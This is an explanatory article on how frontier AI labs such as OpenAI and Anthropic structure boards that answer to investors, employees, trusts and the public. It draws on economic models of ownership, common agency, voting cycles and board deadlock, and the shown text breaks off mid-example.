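# Governance of frontier AI labs whose boards answer to several constituencies

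## What does it mean for an AI lab's board to answer to several constituencies?

Frontier AI labs are the companies that build the most capable AI systems. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind; Meta; and xAI. A board of directors oversees each lab or its parent company. In an ordinary company, the stockholders elect the board, which runs the business for them. But a charity appoints the directors of OpenAI's business, and trustees with no financial stake elect most of Anthropic's directors. Both companies have also taken money from investors, given stock to employees and declared a purpose that concerns the public. Investors, employees and the public are each a constituency, meaning a group with its own interest in a company and some claim on its decisions.

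### Boards, elections and duties

A board leaves day-to-day management to executives. In the post that introduced its trust, Anthropic explains that a board usually selects and oversees the leadership team, especially the chief executive, and those executives hire and manage the employees. Directors normally decide by majority vote, and no director has authority alone. A group that fills four of seven seats can therefore prevail on most questions if its directors agree.

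Stockholders ordinarily elect directors, can remove them, and can sue them for breach of duty. Companies also tend to pay directors partly in stock, so that directors gain when stockholders do. The power to remove directors matters about as much as the power to elect them, because directors have a reason to keep a group content between elections if it can dismiss them at any time. At Alphabet, Google's parent company, for instance, all directors stand for election every year and stockholders can remove them with or without cause, according to its *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026).

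Directors owe a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to act loyally and carefully for those whose interests the company serves. Loyalty bars them from using their position to enrich themselves at the company's expense, and care requires them to inform themselves before they decide. Directors still have wide discretion. Courts in Delaware, the legal home of most large American companies, generally defer to a business decision if informed directors without a conflict of interest made it in good faith, even when it turns out badly.

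Lawyers have long disagreed about whether the directors of an ordinary company may put customers or the general public ahead of stockholders. Anthropic did not take a side, but observed that only stockholders can elect, remove or sue directors, so directors are under pressure to favor stockholders' financial interests whichever legal theory is correct.

### Votes without money, and money without votes

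An ordinary share of stock carries control rights and cash-flow rights. Control rights are the power to elect or remove directors, or to approve or block decisions. Cash-flow rights are the claim to part of the company's profits or sale value. A company can separate the two by issuing several share classes, which are kinds of stock with different rights.

Meta has the simplest version. Its Class A shares carry one vote each and its Class B shares carry ten. According to Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026), there were about 2,196 million Class A shares and 342 million Class B shares in April 2026, and Mark Zuckerberg, the founder and chief executive, controlled nearly all of Class B. This gives him about 13.5% of the shares but 60.8% of the votes. He can therefore decide a stockholder election alone, while other stockholders bear most of the gain or loss from his choices. Meta's board defends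 the arrangement by saying it lets directors and managers focus on the long term, and in 2026 it advised stockholders to vote against a proposal on the subject.

Share structures with more than one class of stock are no longer unusual. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, showing that 41% of companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had such a structure, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades.

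Giving some shares extra votes is only one way to separate voting power from economic ownership. Anthropic, which listed in November 2026, gave the Founder LLC, a company of its seven co-founders, a single share that carries 50.1% of the general stockholder vote and has no claim on profits. Amazon and Google hold 14.6% and 13.4% of Anthropic in shares that have a full claim on profits but no general vote, according to the final prospectus, as reported by Lichtenberg (2026) in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*. The seven founders together own 12.6%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic IPO* (2026), so each of the two cloud companies has a larger economic stake than the founders combined. A share class can also carry the right to fill particular board seats, which is how Anthropic's trust elects its directors.

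Some control rights don't concern elections. The charity that oversees OpenAI can halt the release of a model, according to the *November update* from Not For Private Gain, a group that campaigned over OpenAI's restructuring. A right to advance notice is weaker. Anthropic's trustees must receive notice of certain actions that could significantly alter the company, but notice gives them only information and some time, not a veto.

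### Three legal forms

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and a stated public purpose. For example, the directors of Vital Farms, a listed American egg producer with this legal form, may spend more on the welfare of hens than profit alone would justify, and a stockholder cannot defeat that choice merely by showing that a cheaper one existed. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before it sells shares to the public, states that its public purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

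The public benefit corporation form changes what directors must consider, but it does not by itself change who elects them, and it gives the public neither a vote nor a right to sue. Anthropic said it went beyond this form because the form legally allows directors to weigh the public interest but does not make them accountable to anyone except stockholders.

A nonprofit parent does change who elects the directors. A nonprofit has no stockholders and may not pay out its surplus to insiders, and its own directors owe their duty to its charitable mission. If it can appoint a company's board, the people who choose the company's directors have no personal claim on the profits by virtue of that role. OpenAI is the example among the labs. It states in *Our structure* that the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of OpenAI Group, the public benefit corporation that runs the business,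 and can replace them at any time. Not For Private Gain adds that only the Foundation can appoint those directors, but that its right to remove them is not exclusive.

The least familiar form is the purpose trust. In an ordinary trust, trustees hold property for named beneficiaries, such as a person's children, who can go to court if the trustees misbehave. A purpose trust serves a stated purpose instead of beneficiaries. In 2022, the family of the founder of Patagonia, the outdoor clothing company, gave all of the voting stock, and with it control of the company, to a purpose trust set up to protect the company's values. That stock made up 2% of the shares. The family gave the other 98%, which had no votes but carried most of the financial value, to a nonprofit.

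Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is also a purpose trust, though it owns no comparable stake and shares control with others. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by its designers Morley, Berger and Simmerman, describes the trust's purpose as mirroring the company's own. The company chose the first trustees, and serving trustees have since appointed new ones, much as the directors of a nonprofit hospital do. This protects trustees from investors who want to replace them, but it also means that no outside group can vote out trustees who do the job poorly. The designers tried to offset this with one-year terms and a duty to consult the company on appointments.

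### Appointment, duty and ownership

The phrase "a board that answers to several constituencies" can describe three different situations, and people often run them together.

Sometimes a board answers to several constituencies because different groups choose different directors. At Anthropic, the trust elects four of the seven directors and the general stockholder vote elects three (Zinner 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*, citing the final prospectus). If the trust and the founders disagree about something important, the directors can split too.

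Sometimes it means that every director has a duty to weigh several interests, no matter who chose that director. A single body appoints OpenAI Group's directors, so none of them owe their seats to investors, but all of them must consider investors, other affected people and the mission. Each director balances these interests using their own judgment, and an outsider may find it very hard to tell whether they did so at all.

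Sometimes the constituencies are a company's owners, who want different things from it. This is true of nearly every large company. An index fund, a founder and an employee with stock to sell may all hold Meta shares and disagree about how much it should spend on research. The differences can be sharper at an AI lab. Anthropic's prospectus, as Lichtenberg quotes it, describes Amazon, Google and Microsoft as firms that "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors." But having several kinds of owner does not give a company a board that represents them all. Amazon and Google have no vote in the general election of Anthropic's directors, so any influence they have must come some other way.

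A company can have some of these features without the others. Meta's owners have different aims, but its directors owe the ordinary duty to stockholders and are chosen by a single electorate, which one man dominates. OpenAI Group has varied owners and a broad duty, but a single body appoints its directors. Anthropic has varied owners and a broad duty, and it divides the power to appoint directors.

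Under Delaware law, all of a company's directors owe it the same duties, regardless of who elected them. A director elected by Anthropic's trust must therefore consider the stockholders' financial interests, and a director elected by the founders must consider the public interest. How far practice follows the law is less certain. Anthropic designed its governance on the assumption that the power to elect directors influences their conduct. The company argued that directors would have an incentive to balance public and private interests because a majority of them would be accountable to the trust as well as to stockholders. If directors reliably followed their legal duty regardless of who could dismiss them, Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation would have been enough, and the trust would add little.

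### Why the labs chose these forms

AI labs' boards answer to several constituencies partly because the labs need to raise money. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most of the work people do) benefits all of humanity. A nonprofit can accept donations and borrow, but it cannot sell shares. In 2019 OpenAI therefore created a for-profit subsidiary to expand its research and products. Before it turned that subsidiary into a public benefit corporation in October 2025, OpenAI said the change would let it raise the capital its mission required while the nonprofit stayed in control.

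Anthropic's public offering in November 2026 raised about $81 billion before the banks handling the sale took up their option on extra shares. Those shares and a private sale to seven technology companies brought the total to nearly $120 billion, according to Zinner. The company had also committed to spending roughly $900 billion in the future, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure, with about $70.7 billion due within twelve months. Few charities or founders could supply such sums, and investors who do supply them expect a return.

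The other part is Anthropic's belief that profit leaves out externalities, which are costs or benefits that a transaction imposes on people who took no part in it, as when a factory pollutes a river. Customers, workers and suppliers deal with a company directly and can bargain for terms that protect them, but the general public cannot. The larger a company's effects on the public, the less one should expect a board that answers only to stockholders to serve the public's interests. Governments usually deal with externalities through law, but Anthropic held that AI was advancing too fast for law and social norms to keep up, and that its effects might range from great gains in health to threats to humanity as a whole. It concluded that it should build some of the missing restraint into its own governance.

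Morley and colleagues report that Anthropic's founders saw safety and profit as going together, since a lab can lead on safety only if it also leads in technology and sales. The company expected the trust to leave ordinary commercial decisions alone and focus on extreme events. Its example was making sure executives have reason to test future models carefully for catastrophic risks when the race to market might tempt them to hurry.

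OpenAI argued in *Built to benefit everyone* that the Foundation's control keeps the mission at the center, and that giving the company the same mission ensures that mission and commercial success advance together.

All of these accounts come from the companies or, in the case of Morley and colleagues, from the lawyers who designed the trust for Anthropic. They are good evidence of the reasons the labs gave but weak evidence that the designs work. The externalities argument explains why trustees without a financial stake should choose directors, but it is a much weaker reason for seven founders to hold a majority of the remaining vote however much new stock the company issues. Justifying that also requires assuming that the founders will protect the mission better than other stockholders would.

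### Five labs compared

For Google DeepMind and xAI, the table lists the parent company's board and owners. Google DeepMind is part of Google, which Alphabet wholly owns, and xAI has been part of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX since February 2026. OpenAI's percentages date from the closing of its restructuring in October 2025. Anthropic's date from just after its November 2026 offering and exclude the underwriters' extra shares.

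| Lab | Who elects the directors | Who holds most of the economic value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation appoints all directors of OpenAI Group | Investors and current and former employees, with 74% (Microsoft alone about 27%); the Foundation held 26% |
| Anthropic | The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of seven; the general stockholder vote, 50.1% of which belongs to the Founder LLC, elects three | Holders other than the founders, with about 87% (Amazon 14.6%, Google 13.4%) |
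| Google DeepMind | Holders of Alphabet's Class A and Class B stock; co-founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin have about 53% of the votes | Alphabet's stockholders at large; the ten-vote Class B shares are about 7% of all shares |
| Meta | Stockholders; Mark Zuckerberg has 60.8% of the votes | Stockholders other than Zuckerberg, with about 86.5% of the shares |
| xAI | Stockholders of SpaceX | Stockholders of SpaceX |

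## Why do most firms give control to a single group of owners?

At Alphabet and Meta, as at most large companies, stockholders elect the whole board. Henry Hansmann, a law professor at Yale, argued in *The Ownership of Enterprise* (1996) that control tends to go to whichever group can hold it at the lowest total cost to everyone who deals with the firm. He restated the theory in *Ownership and Organizational Form* (2006).

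That group need not be investors. Farmers own many of the cooperatives that sell their crops, senior lawyers own law firms, and policyholders own mutual insurance companies. Large firms that split ownership between two or more such groups are much rarer.

### The costs of contracting and of ownership

Hansmann defines owners as people who have both the right to control a firm and the right to its net earnings. People who control a firm but cannot keep its earnings have little reason to increase them, so most firms give both rights to the same people. Lawyers still argue about whether stockholders own a corporation, and *The Corporation as an Evolved Organizational Design* (Langlois 2026) defends the view that they do. Hansmann's theory applies either way, because it defines owners only by these two rights.

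A firm's owners are nearly always people who supply it or buy from it, whom Hansmann calls its patrons. Investors are patrons too, since they supply capital.

A patron who deals with a firm without owning it faces costs of contracting. In the early twentieth century, for instance, American farmers could not tell what was in a bag of fertilizer, and investor-owned makers took advantage of this. Farmers responded by setting up supply cooperatives, which had no reason to cheat their own members. Market power can also create these costs, as when many small farmers face one large buyer, and so can lock-in. Bank of America once owned the VISA brand and licensed it to other banks, which worried that Bank of America could exploit them once they depended on the brand. It eventually sold VISA to those banks.

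Investors have a similar problem. A firm that borrows for many years can put the money into very risky ventures, or pay it out to its owners, and leave the lenders with the losses. A contract that prevents this is hard to write because the lenders would have to say in advance which investments the firm may make. If the suppliers of capital control the firm, it no longer has a reason to treat them this way.

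But ownership has costs as well. Owners bear risk, they have to watch the managers, and if there are many of them they must somehow decide together. For a firm with *n* groups of patrons, the total cost when group *j* owns it is:

O(*j*) + K(1, *j*) + K(2, *j*) + … + K(*n*, *j*)

O(*j*) is the cost of ownership for group *j*. K(*i*, *j*) is the cost of contracting for group *i* when group *j* owns the firm. This cost depends on both groups because employees, for example, may fare differently under investors than under customers. The efficient owner is the group *j* for which O(*j*) plus the sum of K(*i*, *j*) over all other groups *i* is smallest.

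### A worked example

Suppose an AI company affects investors, employees and the public, and a public-interest body could act for the public. The figures below are invented and are in millions of dollars a year. Hansmann's formula counts only groups that deal with the firm, so the column for the public extends it to harm the company does not pay for.

| Who controls the company | Cost of ownership | Cost to investors | Cost to employees | Cost to the public | Total |
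| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Investors | 10 | 0 | 15 | 20 | 45 |
| Employees | 20 | 35 | 0 | 20 | 75 |
| Public-interest body | 25 | 40 | 15 | 0 | 80 |
| All three, if they never disagree | 20 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 35 |

Giving control to investors alone costs less than giving it to either of the other two groups alone, mainly because excluding investors from control is so expensive. Sharing control among all three groups costs even less, because each group can then resist the treatment it fears most.

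But the three groups will disagree. Investors may want to release a model in March while the public-interest body wants six more months of testing and the employees want to work on something else. If the resulting meetings, delays and bad compromises cost $25 million a year, shared control costs $60 million in total, compared with $45 million for investor control. With these figures, shared control is cheaper only if disagreement costs less than $10 million a year.

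Hansmann divides these costs of collective decision into the effort of deciding (informing the owners, arguing, forming and breaking coalitions) and the poor decisions that may result. He expects both to rise as the owners' interests diverge, and he thinks they largely determine which forms of ownership survive. As evidence, he describes how firms keep their owners' interests similar, even at a disadvantage to the business. Farm marketing cooperatives typically handle a single crop, although handling several would spread their risk. Leading law firms once commonly divided profits among partners strictly by age, which gave partners no financial reason to work harder but avoided a yearly fight over shares.

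This evidence is suggestive, and Hansmann says that systematic data are lacking. He also can't tell whether most of the cost comes from the decision-making process or from the decisions themselves. And he makes an exception for firms with only two or three owners, which often do combine different interests, as when one partner supplies the money and another runs the business. Apparently a group that small can negotiate its differences. Anthropic has thousands of stockholders, but the trust and the Founder LLC hold most of the power to elect its directors, so in this respect it may be closer to a small partnership than to a large cooperative.

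### When a vote picks the wrong option

In *The Governance of Exchanges* (1996), the economists Oliver Hart and John Moore studied the cost of poor decisions by comparing two ways to own a stock exchange. In a members' cooperative, the traders own the exchange and have one vote each. Under outside ownership, an investor who does not trade there runs it for profit. They found that the cooperative becomes less efficient relative to outside ownership as competition increases and as members' interests become more skewed.

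To see why skew matters, suppose five members are voting on how much to spend on a new trading system, and they want to spend $1 million, $2 million, $3 million, $4 million and $5 million. A majority prefers $3 million to any other amount, and $3 million is also the average. If the last member wants to spend $20 million instead, the vote still comes out at $3 million, but the average rises to $6 million.

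If each member's loss is the square of the difference between the result and what that member wanted, the total loss is smallest when the result is the average of what the members wanted. The total loss is 295 if they spend $3 million and 250 if they spend $6 million. Majority voting doesn't account for this difference because a vote shows which side a member is on, but not how much that member has at stake.

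Differences among members do not by themselves make a vote inefficient. In the first version of the example, the members disagreed just as openly, but their wishes were spread evenly and the vote did no harm. Hart and Moore (1998), in *Cooperatives vs. Outside Ownership*, add that members who all rank the options in the same order vote unanimously for the efficient one. An outside owner then typically does worse, because it caters to the marginal customer, who is closest to leaving, rather than the average one. Under perfect competition, the outside owner chooses efficiently and the cooperative typically does not.

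The effects of releasing an AI model could easily be skewed, since many people may gain a little if it comes out sooner, while a few may lose a great deal if it is dangerous. A board that gave each constituency an equal vote would tend to give those few too little weight.

Members could also bargain. In the example, moving from $3 million to $6 million adds 48 to the first four members' combined losses and cuts the fifth member's loss by 93, so the fifth could compensate the others and still come out ahead. Pirrong (1999), in *A Theory of Financial Exchange Organization*, objects that Hart and Moore's voting model leaves out such bargains and the committees and procedures that exchanges create to support them. Hart and Moore rule out later renegotiation by assuming that members have private information. This is sometimes realistic, since a member who expects compensation has reason to exaggerate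 the loss. Anthropic's trustees and founders could still trade concessions, such as a later release for a larger computing budget, but a future victim who does not know about the discussion has nothing to offer in such a trade.

### Several objectives and several principals

Another objection is that managers who serve several constituencies end up accountable to none. Economists usually call these constituencies stakeholders and contrast a stakeholder view of the company with a shareholder view. In a survey that Magill, Quinzii and Rochet (2015) cite, 76% of chief executives in the United States and 70% in the United Kingdom chose the shareholder view.

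Jensen (2001), in *Value Maximization, Stakeholder Theory, and the Corporate Objective Function*, argues that nobody can maximize in more than one dimension, so purposeful behavior requires a single objective. A manager told to maximize both profit and safety has no way to decide on a plan that adds ten units of profit but removes two units of safety. If the board values a unit of safety at six units of profit, the plan loses the equivalent of twelve units of profit to gain ten, and the manager should reject it. Weighting the two aims combines them into one objective, so Jensen's argument counts against having several aims only when they are unweighted.

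Public benefit corporations still have this problem, because the law does not specify how their directors should weigh the interests they must balance. The directors have to choose the weights themselves and can change them from one decision to the next without telling anyone.

Jensen proposes that firms maximize their total market value. He says this maximizes social welfare "in the absence of externalities and monopoly", a demanding condition for a company that expects its product to affect nearly everyone.

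*Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (Hart and Zingales, 2017) questions whether market value measures even what stockholders want, since they may also care about other people. If a factory can save $10 million by dumping waste that costs $50 million to clean up, a stockholder who cares about the river would rather give up a share of the $10 million than receive it and donate toward the cleanup. The usual advice, that a company should make money and let its owners give it away, works only when someone can undo the harm cheaply.

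Hart and Zingales propose letting stockholders vote on company policy. Chicago Booth's *Why Companies Shouldn’t Maximize Only Profits* explains that a vote would have no downside even if only some stockholders have social aims, since those who care only about profit can vote the proposal down. Such votes would change little at OpenAI, whose investors do not choose the directors, or at Anthropic, where an ordinary ballot would mainly reflect what the founders want. People who own no stock would still count only as far as stockholders cared about them.

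Another difficulty arises when the constituencies try to influence management separately. Economists call someone who acts for others an agent, and the people the agent acts for principals. *Common Agency* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1986) models several principals who independently try to influence the same agent.

Suppose a chief executive can spend each week on either sales or safety testing. Investors offer $100,000 for each week spent on sales, and a safety body offers $100,000 for each week spent on testing. The executive earns the same either way, so the bonuses don't affect the choice. If the safety body instead imposes a $60,000 penalty for each week spent on sales, the investors' bonus is worth only $40,000 to the executive, and the investors may raise it in response. A single principal who cared about both tasks could decide how the executive should divide the time and pay for that.

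Bernheim and Whinston found that independent principals always pay the lowest possible total for whatever action they get from their agent, but it may be the wrong action. The action is efficient only if colluding would have let them obtain the ideal action for the same cost as if they could observe the agent's effort. A board cannot see most of what a chief executive does, so this condition is hard to meet.

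Principals can sometimes limit the damage by coordinating. *Incentives in Common Agency*, a paper from the Montreal research center CIRANO, proposes a form of monitoring that can lead principals to coordinate their rewards, so that the agent gains from doing both tasks well. This monitoring works only if the agent's aversion to risk falls quickly enough as the agent's wealth rises. Similarly, a lab might pay a sales bonus only after a product has passed a safety review.

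Bebchuk and Tallarita (2021) argue in *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* that directors who owe their seats and part of their pay to stockholders have little reason to help other groups merely because the law permits it. They conclude that relying on directors and executives to protect stakeholders is "inadequate and substantially counterproductive". It can make these leaders less accountable to stockholders without making them accountable to anyone else, and it can delay laws that would protect stakeholders better.

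Anthropic created its trust in response to much the same concern. The argument about elections is therefore much weaker against Anthropic or OpenAI than against an ordinary company that promises to consider everyone. The argument about pay still applies to executives and employees who own a lot of stock. The worry about accountability applies instead to the trustees and foundation directors, whom no outside group can vote out.

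### What investors need before they pay

The economist Jean Tirole defended a broader idea of corporate governance than most of his colleagues, defining it as the design of institutions that make managers take account of the welfare of all stakeholders. Even so, *Corporate Governance* (Tirole 2000) identified three obstacles to giving managers duties to all stakeholders while sharing control among them: too little income that the firm can credibly promise to investors, deadlock on the board, and no clear mission for managers.

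Pledgeable income is the part of a project's income that a firm can credibly promise to investors. It is less than the whole, because managers need a share of success to give them a reason to work. In Tirole's model, investors fund a project if:

p × (R − B / (p − q)) ≥ I − A

The project costs I, and the entrepreneur puts in A of her own money. It brings in R if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. The chance of success is p if she works hard and q if she does not, but slacking gives her a private benefit worth B.

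Suppose the project costs $100 million and she has $20 million, so she needs $80 million from investors. Success would bring in $200 million. Her chance of success is 60% if she works hard and 40% if she slacks, and slacking is worth $10 million to her. With hard work, the project brings in $120 million on average, so it is worth doing. But she will work hard only if the extra 20-point chance of success is worth at least $10 million to her, so she must receive at least $50 million if the project succeeds. That leaves up to $150 million for investors if it succeeds, or $90 million on average, which is enough for them to put in the $80 million.

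Now suppose investors expect that, if the project succeeds, the board will spend $20 million of the proceeds on other constituencies. Their average return falls to 60% of $130 million, or $78 million, so they refuse to invest. The project is as valuable as before, but the firm can no longer promise enough of that value to the people who would finance it. If the entrepreneur had $25 million of her own instead of $20 million, they would invest.

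Anthropic's public offering shows that a firm can attract investment even when control is divided. Tirole's formula suggests why: investors can give up part of the value of success and still profit if that value is large enough. Anthropic's investors may also have expected the trust to cost them little in ordinary times. The offering doesn't show whether they would have paid more for the same shares without the trust.

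The lack of a clear mission may be harder to fix with incentive pay. A board can pay managers according to profit or the stock price, but it has no comparable measure of everyone's welfare. The problem is worse when disasters are rare. The board sees revenue every quarter, but after five years without a disaster it may be unable to tell whether the company was careful or lucky.

### People who have no contract with the firm

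Tirole also observed that the economists' case for stockholder control depended on the unstated assumption that strong contracts or laws protect everyone else. He said that nobody had worked out that argument in detail, and that supporters of stakeholder control had not made a convincing case either.

The assumption is fairly reasonable for an AI lab's employees and business customers, who can negotiate, complain or leave. It fails for someone who loses their savings to a criminal who used the lab's model. Tirole considers four ways to protect people without giving them control: contract terms that forbid certain actions, the option to leave, claims whose value does not vary with the firm's decisions, and a wider fiduciary duty. A stranger to the company has signed no contract, has no relationship to leave and holds no claim of a fixed value. Only the wider duty could still help. Anthropic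 and OpenAI Group have both adopted it, but it gives members of the public no right to sue the directors.

Hansmann's evidence from surviving firms is also weaker here. He argues that common forms of ownership should generally be efficient where firms can easily change owners and the law does not strongly favor one form. But a firm survives by keeping down the costs that its own patrons bear. Harm to other people threatens its survival only if a court, a regulator or an angry public penalizes the firm. The prevalence of investor ownership therefore provides considerable evidence about the costs to investors and employees in the worked example, but very little about harm to the public.

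If the harm to the public in that example were three times as large, investor control would cost $85 million a year instead of $45 million. Control by the public-interest body would still cost $80 million, and shared control would cost $70 million, including the $25 million for disagreement. Shared control would therefore be the least expensive option, even though the three groups would disagree as much as before, because excluding the public would now cost more than the disagreement.

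Lawsuits cannot fully close this gap. Limited liability means that stockholders can lose no more than they invested. If a company worth $50 billion causes $500 billion of damage, its owners will not have to pay for most of it, so they have less reason to prevent the accident than the people it would hurt do. Hansmann notes that limited liability toward accident victims is arguably inefficient, and that it may survive because potential victims find it so hard to organize.

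Magill and colleagues model a related failure, in which a large firm spends too little on reducing the risk of events that would hurt its workers and consumers, because stockholders ignore part of that harm. Their remedy is to create tradable rights for employees and consumers and tell managers to maximize the combined value of those rights and the stock. Managers would then have a single number to pursue, which answers Jensen's objection. The result is efficient with one firm, but it may not be with several firms or with people who differ from one another. The remedy would also have to cover more people in the case of AI, since many of those at risk neither work for the lab nor use its products.

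These arguments support protecting the public, but they do not show that a company's board is the best way to do it. Before American states began regulating insurers' reserves in the mid-nineteenth century, only companies owned by their policyholders could sell whole-life insurance, because buyers did not trust anyone else to keep the money safe for decades. Regulation made investor-owned insurers trustworthy enough to compete. If governments could write and enforce adequate safety rules for AI, the case for special boards would weaken in the same way. In arguing for its trust, Anthropic assumes that the law will lag behind AI development.

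Until then, somebody has to act for a public that is too large and scattered to elect directors. Hansmann's closest parallel is the nonprofit, which he thinks suits patrons who need protection but cannot organize as owners. Donors to Oxfam, for example, can't check whether their money bought food for people in a distant famine. They can trust the charity more than a business because the people who run it may not keep any surplus and have to be motivated by pride, professionalism and belief in the cause. OpenAI's foundation and Anthropic's trust apply the same principle to the people who choose the directors, but not to the employees with stock who decide every day how carefully to test a model.

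## How does a divided board reach decisions, and when does it get stuck?

A majority vote always produces a winner when an odd number of directors choose between two options. With three options there may be no stable winner, and a board can also reject a change that every director thinks is an improvement.

### Three options and no winner

Suppose a lab has finished a new model. The board can release it to everyone, release it to a few customers, or delay it for six months. Investors, employees and a public-interest trust have equal numbers of directors, and each group's directors vote together.

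| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Investors | Release | Limited release | Delay |
| Employees | Limited release | Delay | Release |
| Trust | Delay | Release | Limited release |

The employees want a few customers to use the model first, so that they can find its faults before everyone uses it. The trustees want more testing, but if the model has to come out, they would rather let outside researchers examine it than have a few large companies use it in private.

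The investors and the trust prefer release to limited release, the investors and the employees prefer limited release to delay, and the employees and the trust prefer delay to release. Whatever the board picks, two of the three groups would rather have something else. This is a majority cycle, and it can arise even when each group's own ranking is consistent.

If the board votes on these options two at a time, whoever sets the order of the votes can choose the outcome, because the option introduced last wins. If release faces limited release first, release wins and then loses to delay. If limited release faces delay first, limited release wins and then loses to release. If delay faces release first, delay wins and then loses to limited release.

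Directors can resist this by looking ahead. In the first order, the investors prefer release, but they can see that it would later lose to delay, the option they like least. They do better to vote for limited release in the first vote, and it then wins both votes.

*Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022) shows that such foresight often does not limit the power of an agenda setter who can choose each proposal after seeing the last vote, contrary to what economists used to think. She always gets her favorite outcome if there are enough rounds and if, for every other option, there is an alternative that both she and a majority prefer.

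The example meets this condition if a chair without a vote ranks the options as the investors do. Suppose delay is the default and there is time for two votes. The chair first proposes a limited release. The trust's directors dislike it, but they know that if they help defeat it, the chair will propose it again and the investors and employees will pass it. If they accept it now, the chair will use the second vote to propose a full release, which they prefer to a limited one. So they vote for the limited release, and the board ends up with a full release even though a majority would rather have delayed.

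The chair's power in this example depends on a deadline. Ali and colleagues cite earlier models in which a group can always reconsider and the agenda setter has much less power. A fixed launch date could therefore help a chief executive who controls what the board votes on.

The board would avoid a cycle if the trustees ranked limited release second, because that option would then beat both others whatever the order of votes. A cycle also cannot arise if the number of directors is odd, they all place the options on the same line, such as from fastest to slowest, and each prefers options closer to their favorite. Cycles are harder to rule out when the options also differ in who gets access, what they pay and how much testing comes first.

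### Why directors may reject what they all prefer

A board is deadlocked when it keeps the status quo even though every director prefers some available alternative. This can happen without a voting cycle or a tied vote. *Deadlock on the Board* (Donaldson, Malenko and Piacentino, 2020) attributes deadlock to what directors hope to get from later votes.

Suppose a director can accept a compromise on safety testing today that is worth 1 to her, measured against the present policy. If she blocks it, she has a one-half chance of getting her own favorite policy next period, which is worth 3. She discounts next period's benefits by a factor of 0.9, so waiting is worth 0.5 × 3 × 0.9 = 1.35, and she votes against the compromise. If enough of her colleagues have favorites of their own and reason the same way, the board keeps a policy that they all consider worse than the compromise.

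This calculation assumes that the compromise would rule out her favorite for good, that she gains nothing if her favorite never comes up, and that her vote decides the matter. In the full model, a board can replace a compromise later, but a good compromise is harder to replace because the other directors like it.

The model has two dates. At each one, the directors vote on whether to replace the current policy with a single alternative. Every policy has a value between 0 and 1 that all directors share. Some policies also give an extra benefit to directors who are biased toward them, and on what the economists call a diverse board, no majority has the same bias. At the second date, most directors therefore have no favorite at stake and vote for the policy with the higher shared value. A director who hopes that her favorite will come up then has a reason to leave a weak policy in place for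 it to beat. The board is deadlocked at the first date if:

p × b ≥ 1/δ + (v₀ + v₁)/2

Here p is the chance that a director's favorite type of policy comes up next, b is the extra benefit it would give her, and δ is the weight she puts on the future relative to the present. v₀ and v₁ are the shared values of the current policy and the better alternative.

Suppose p is 0.3, b is 5, δ is 1, v₀ is 0.2 and v₁ is 0.6. The left side is 1.5 and the right side is 1.4, so the board keeps the policy worth 0.2. Keeping it raises the expected total over the two dates from 1.88 to 1.92 for a director with no bias toward either policy, but lowers it from 1.28 to 0.72 for stockholders, who receive only the shared value.

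The same motive can make a board replace a good policy with a worse one that will be easier to remove. Donaldson and colleagues call this anti-deadlock and suggest it may be why some boards dismiss a chief executive before finding a successor. In Columbia Business School's *The Key to Solving Deadlocked Boards*, Piacentino gives the example of Uber, whose board left the company without a chief executive for months in 2017 although everyone seemed to agree that any candidate would be better than none. Meg Whitman, a leading candidate, withdrew and said the board was "still too fractured" to make progress on the issues she cared about.

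Deadlock can be risky because it keeps in place whatever the lab is already doing. If the lab is selling a model with weak safeguards, a deadlocked board will leave it on sale.

Shorter tenure reduces deadlock in the model because directors who expect to leave soon care less about winning later votes. With the numbers above, directors always act in stockholders' interest if δ is below about 0.67. Frequent elections have the same effect only if directors doubt they will be reappointed. But short terms can make directors neglect the long run, a serious drawback at a company whose worst risks may take years to appear.

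Donaldson and colleagues found that stockholders do better with a diverse board when directors' biases are small and with an aligned board when biases are large. Directors in a majority that shares a bias have no reason to block improvements now, because they know they will win future votes too. But they will also choose their favorite policies over better ones. Diversity in this model means only that directors want different things, and leaves out the knowledge and ideas that directors with different backgrounds may bring.

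A board with seats for several constituencies is not necessarily diverse by this definition. If the four directors whom Anthropic's trust elects always wanted the same thing, the model would predict that the board would not deadlock and that the other three directors could not stop those four from acting on their bias.

Giving current directors some say over new appointments can also help, since a director who expects to have allies later has less reason to obstruct now. But appointments can be used to cause deadlock. In an earlier draft of the paper, Donaldson, Piacentino and Malenko noted that a chief executive might appoint directors biased against him, because a deadlocked board cannot agree to replace him.

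It is hard to know how often any of this happens, since boards meet in private and most countries do not make them disclose dissenting votes. Donaldson and colleagues cite a 2014 survey in which 67% of directors reported that their board had been unable to decide some issues. They also cite studies in which companies with more diverse boards changed their policies less. Both findings fit the model, but they would also fit a simpler explanation, that directors who lose an argument obstruct the next proposal out of resentment.

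### Disagreement about when to stop

Disagreement about when to abandon an investment may also lead a board to reject it, even if every director considers it worthwhile. *Belief Polarization and Investment* (Garlappi, Giammarino and Lazrak, 2019) illustrates this with a group of four that needs three votes both to start a project and to abandon it.

Say the project is a new kind of model that costs $100 million to develop. Director 1 is the most pessimistic about it and director 4 the most optimistic. If the project goes badly, director 1 will want to cancel first, then director 2, then director 3. Since canceling takes three votes, the project will continue until director 3 wants to cancel too.

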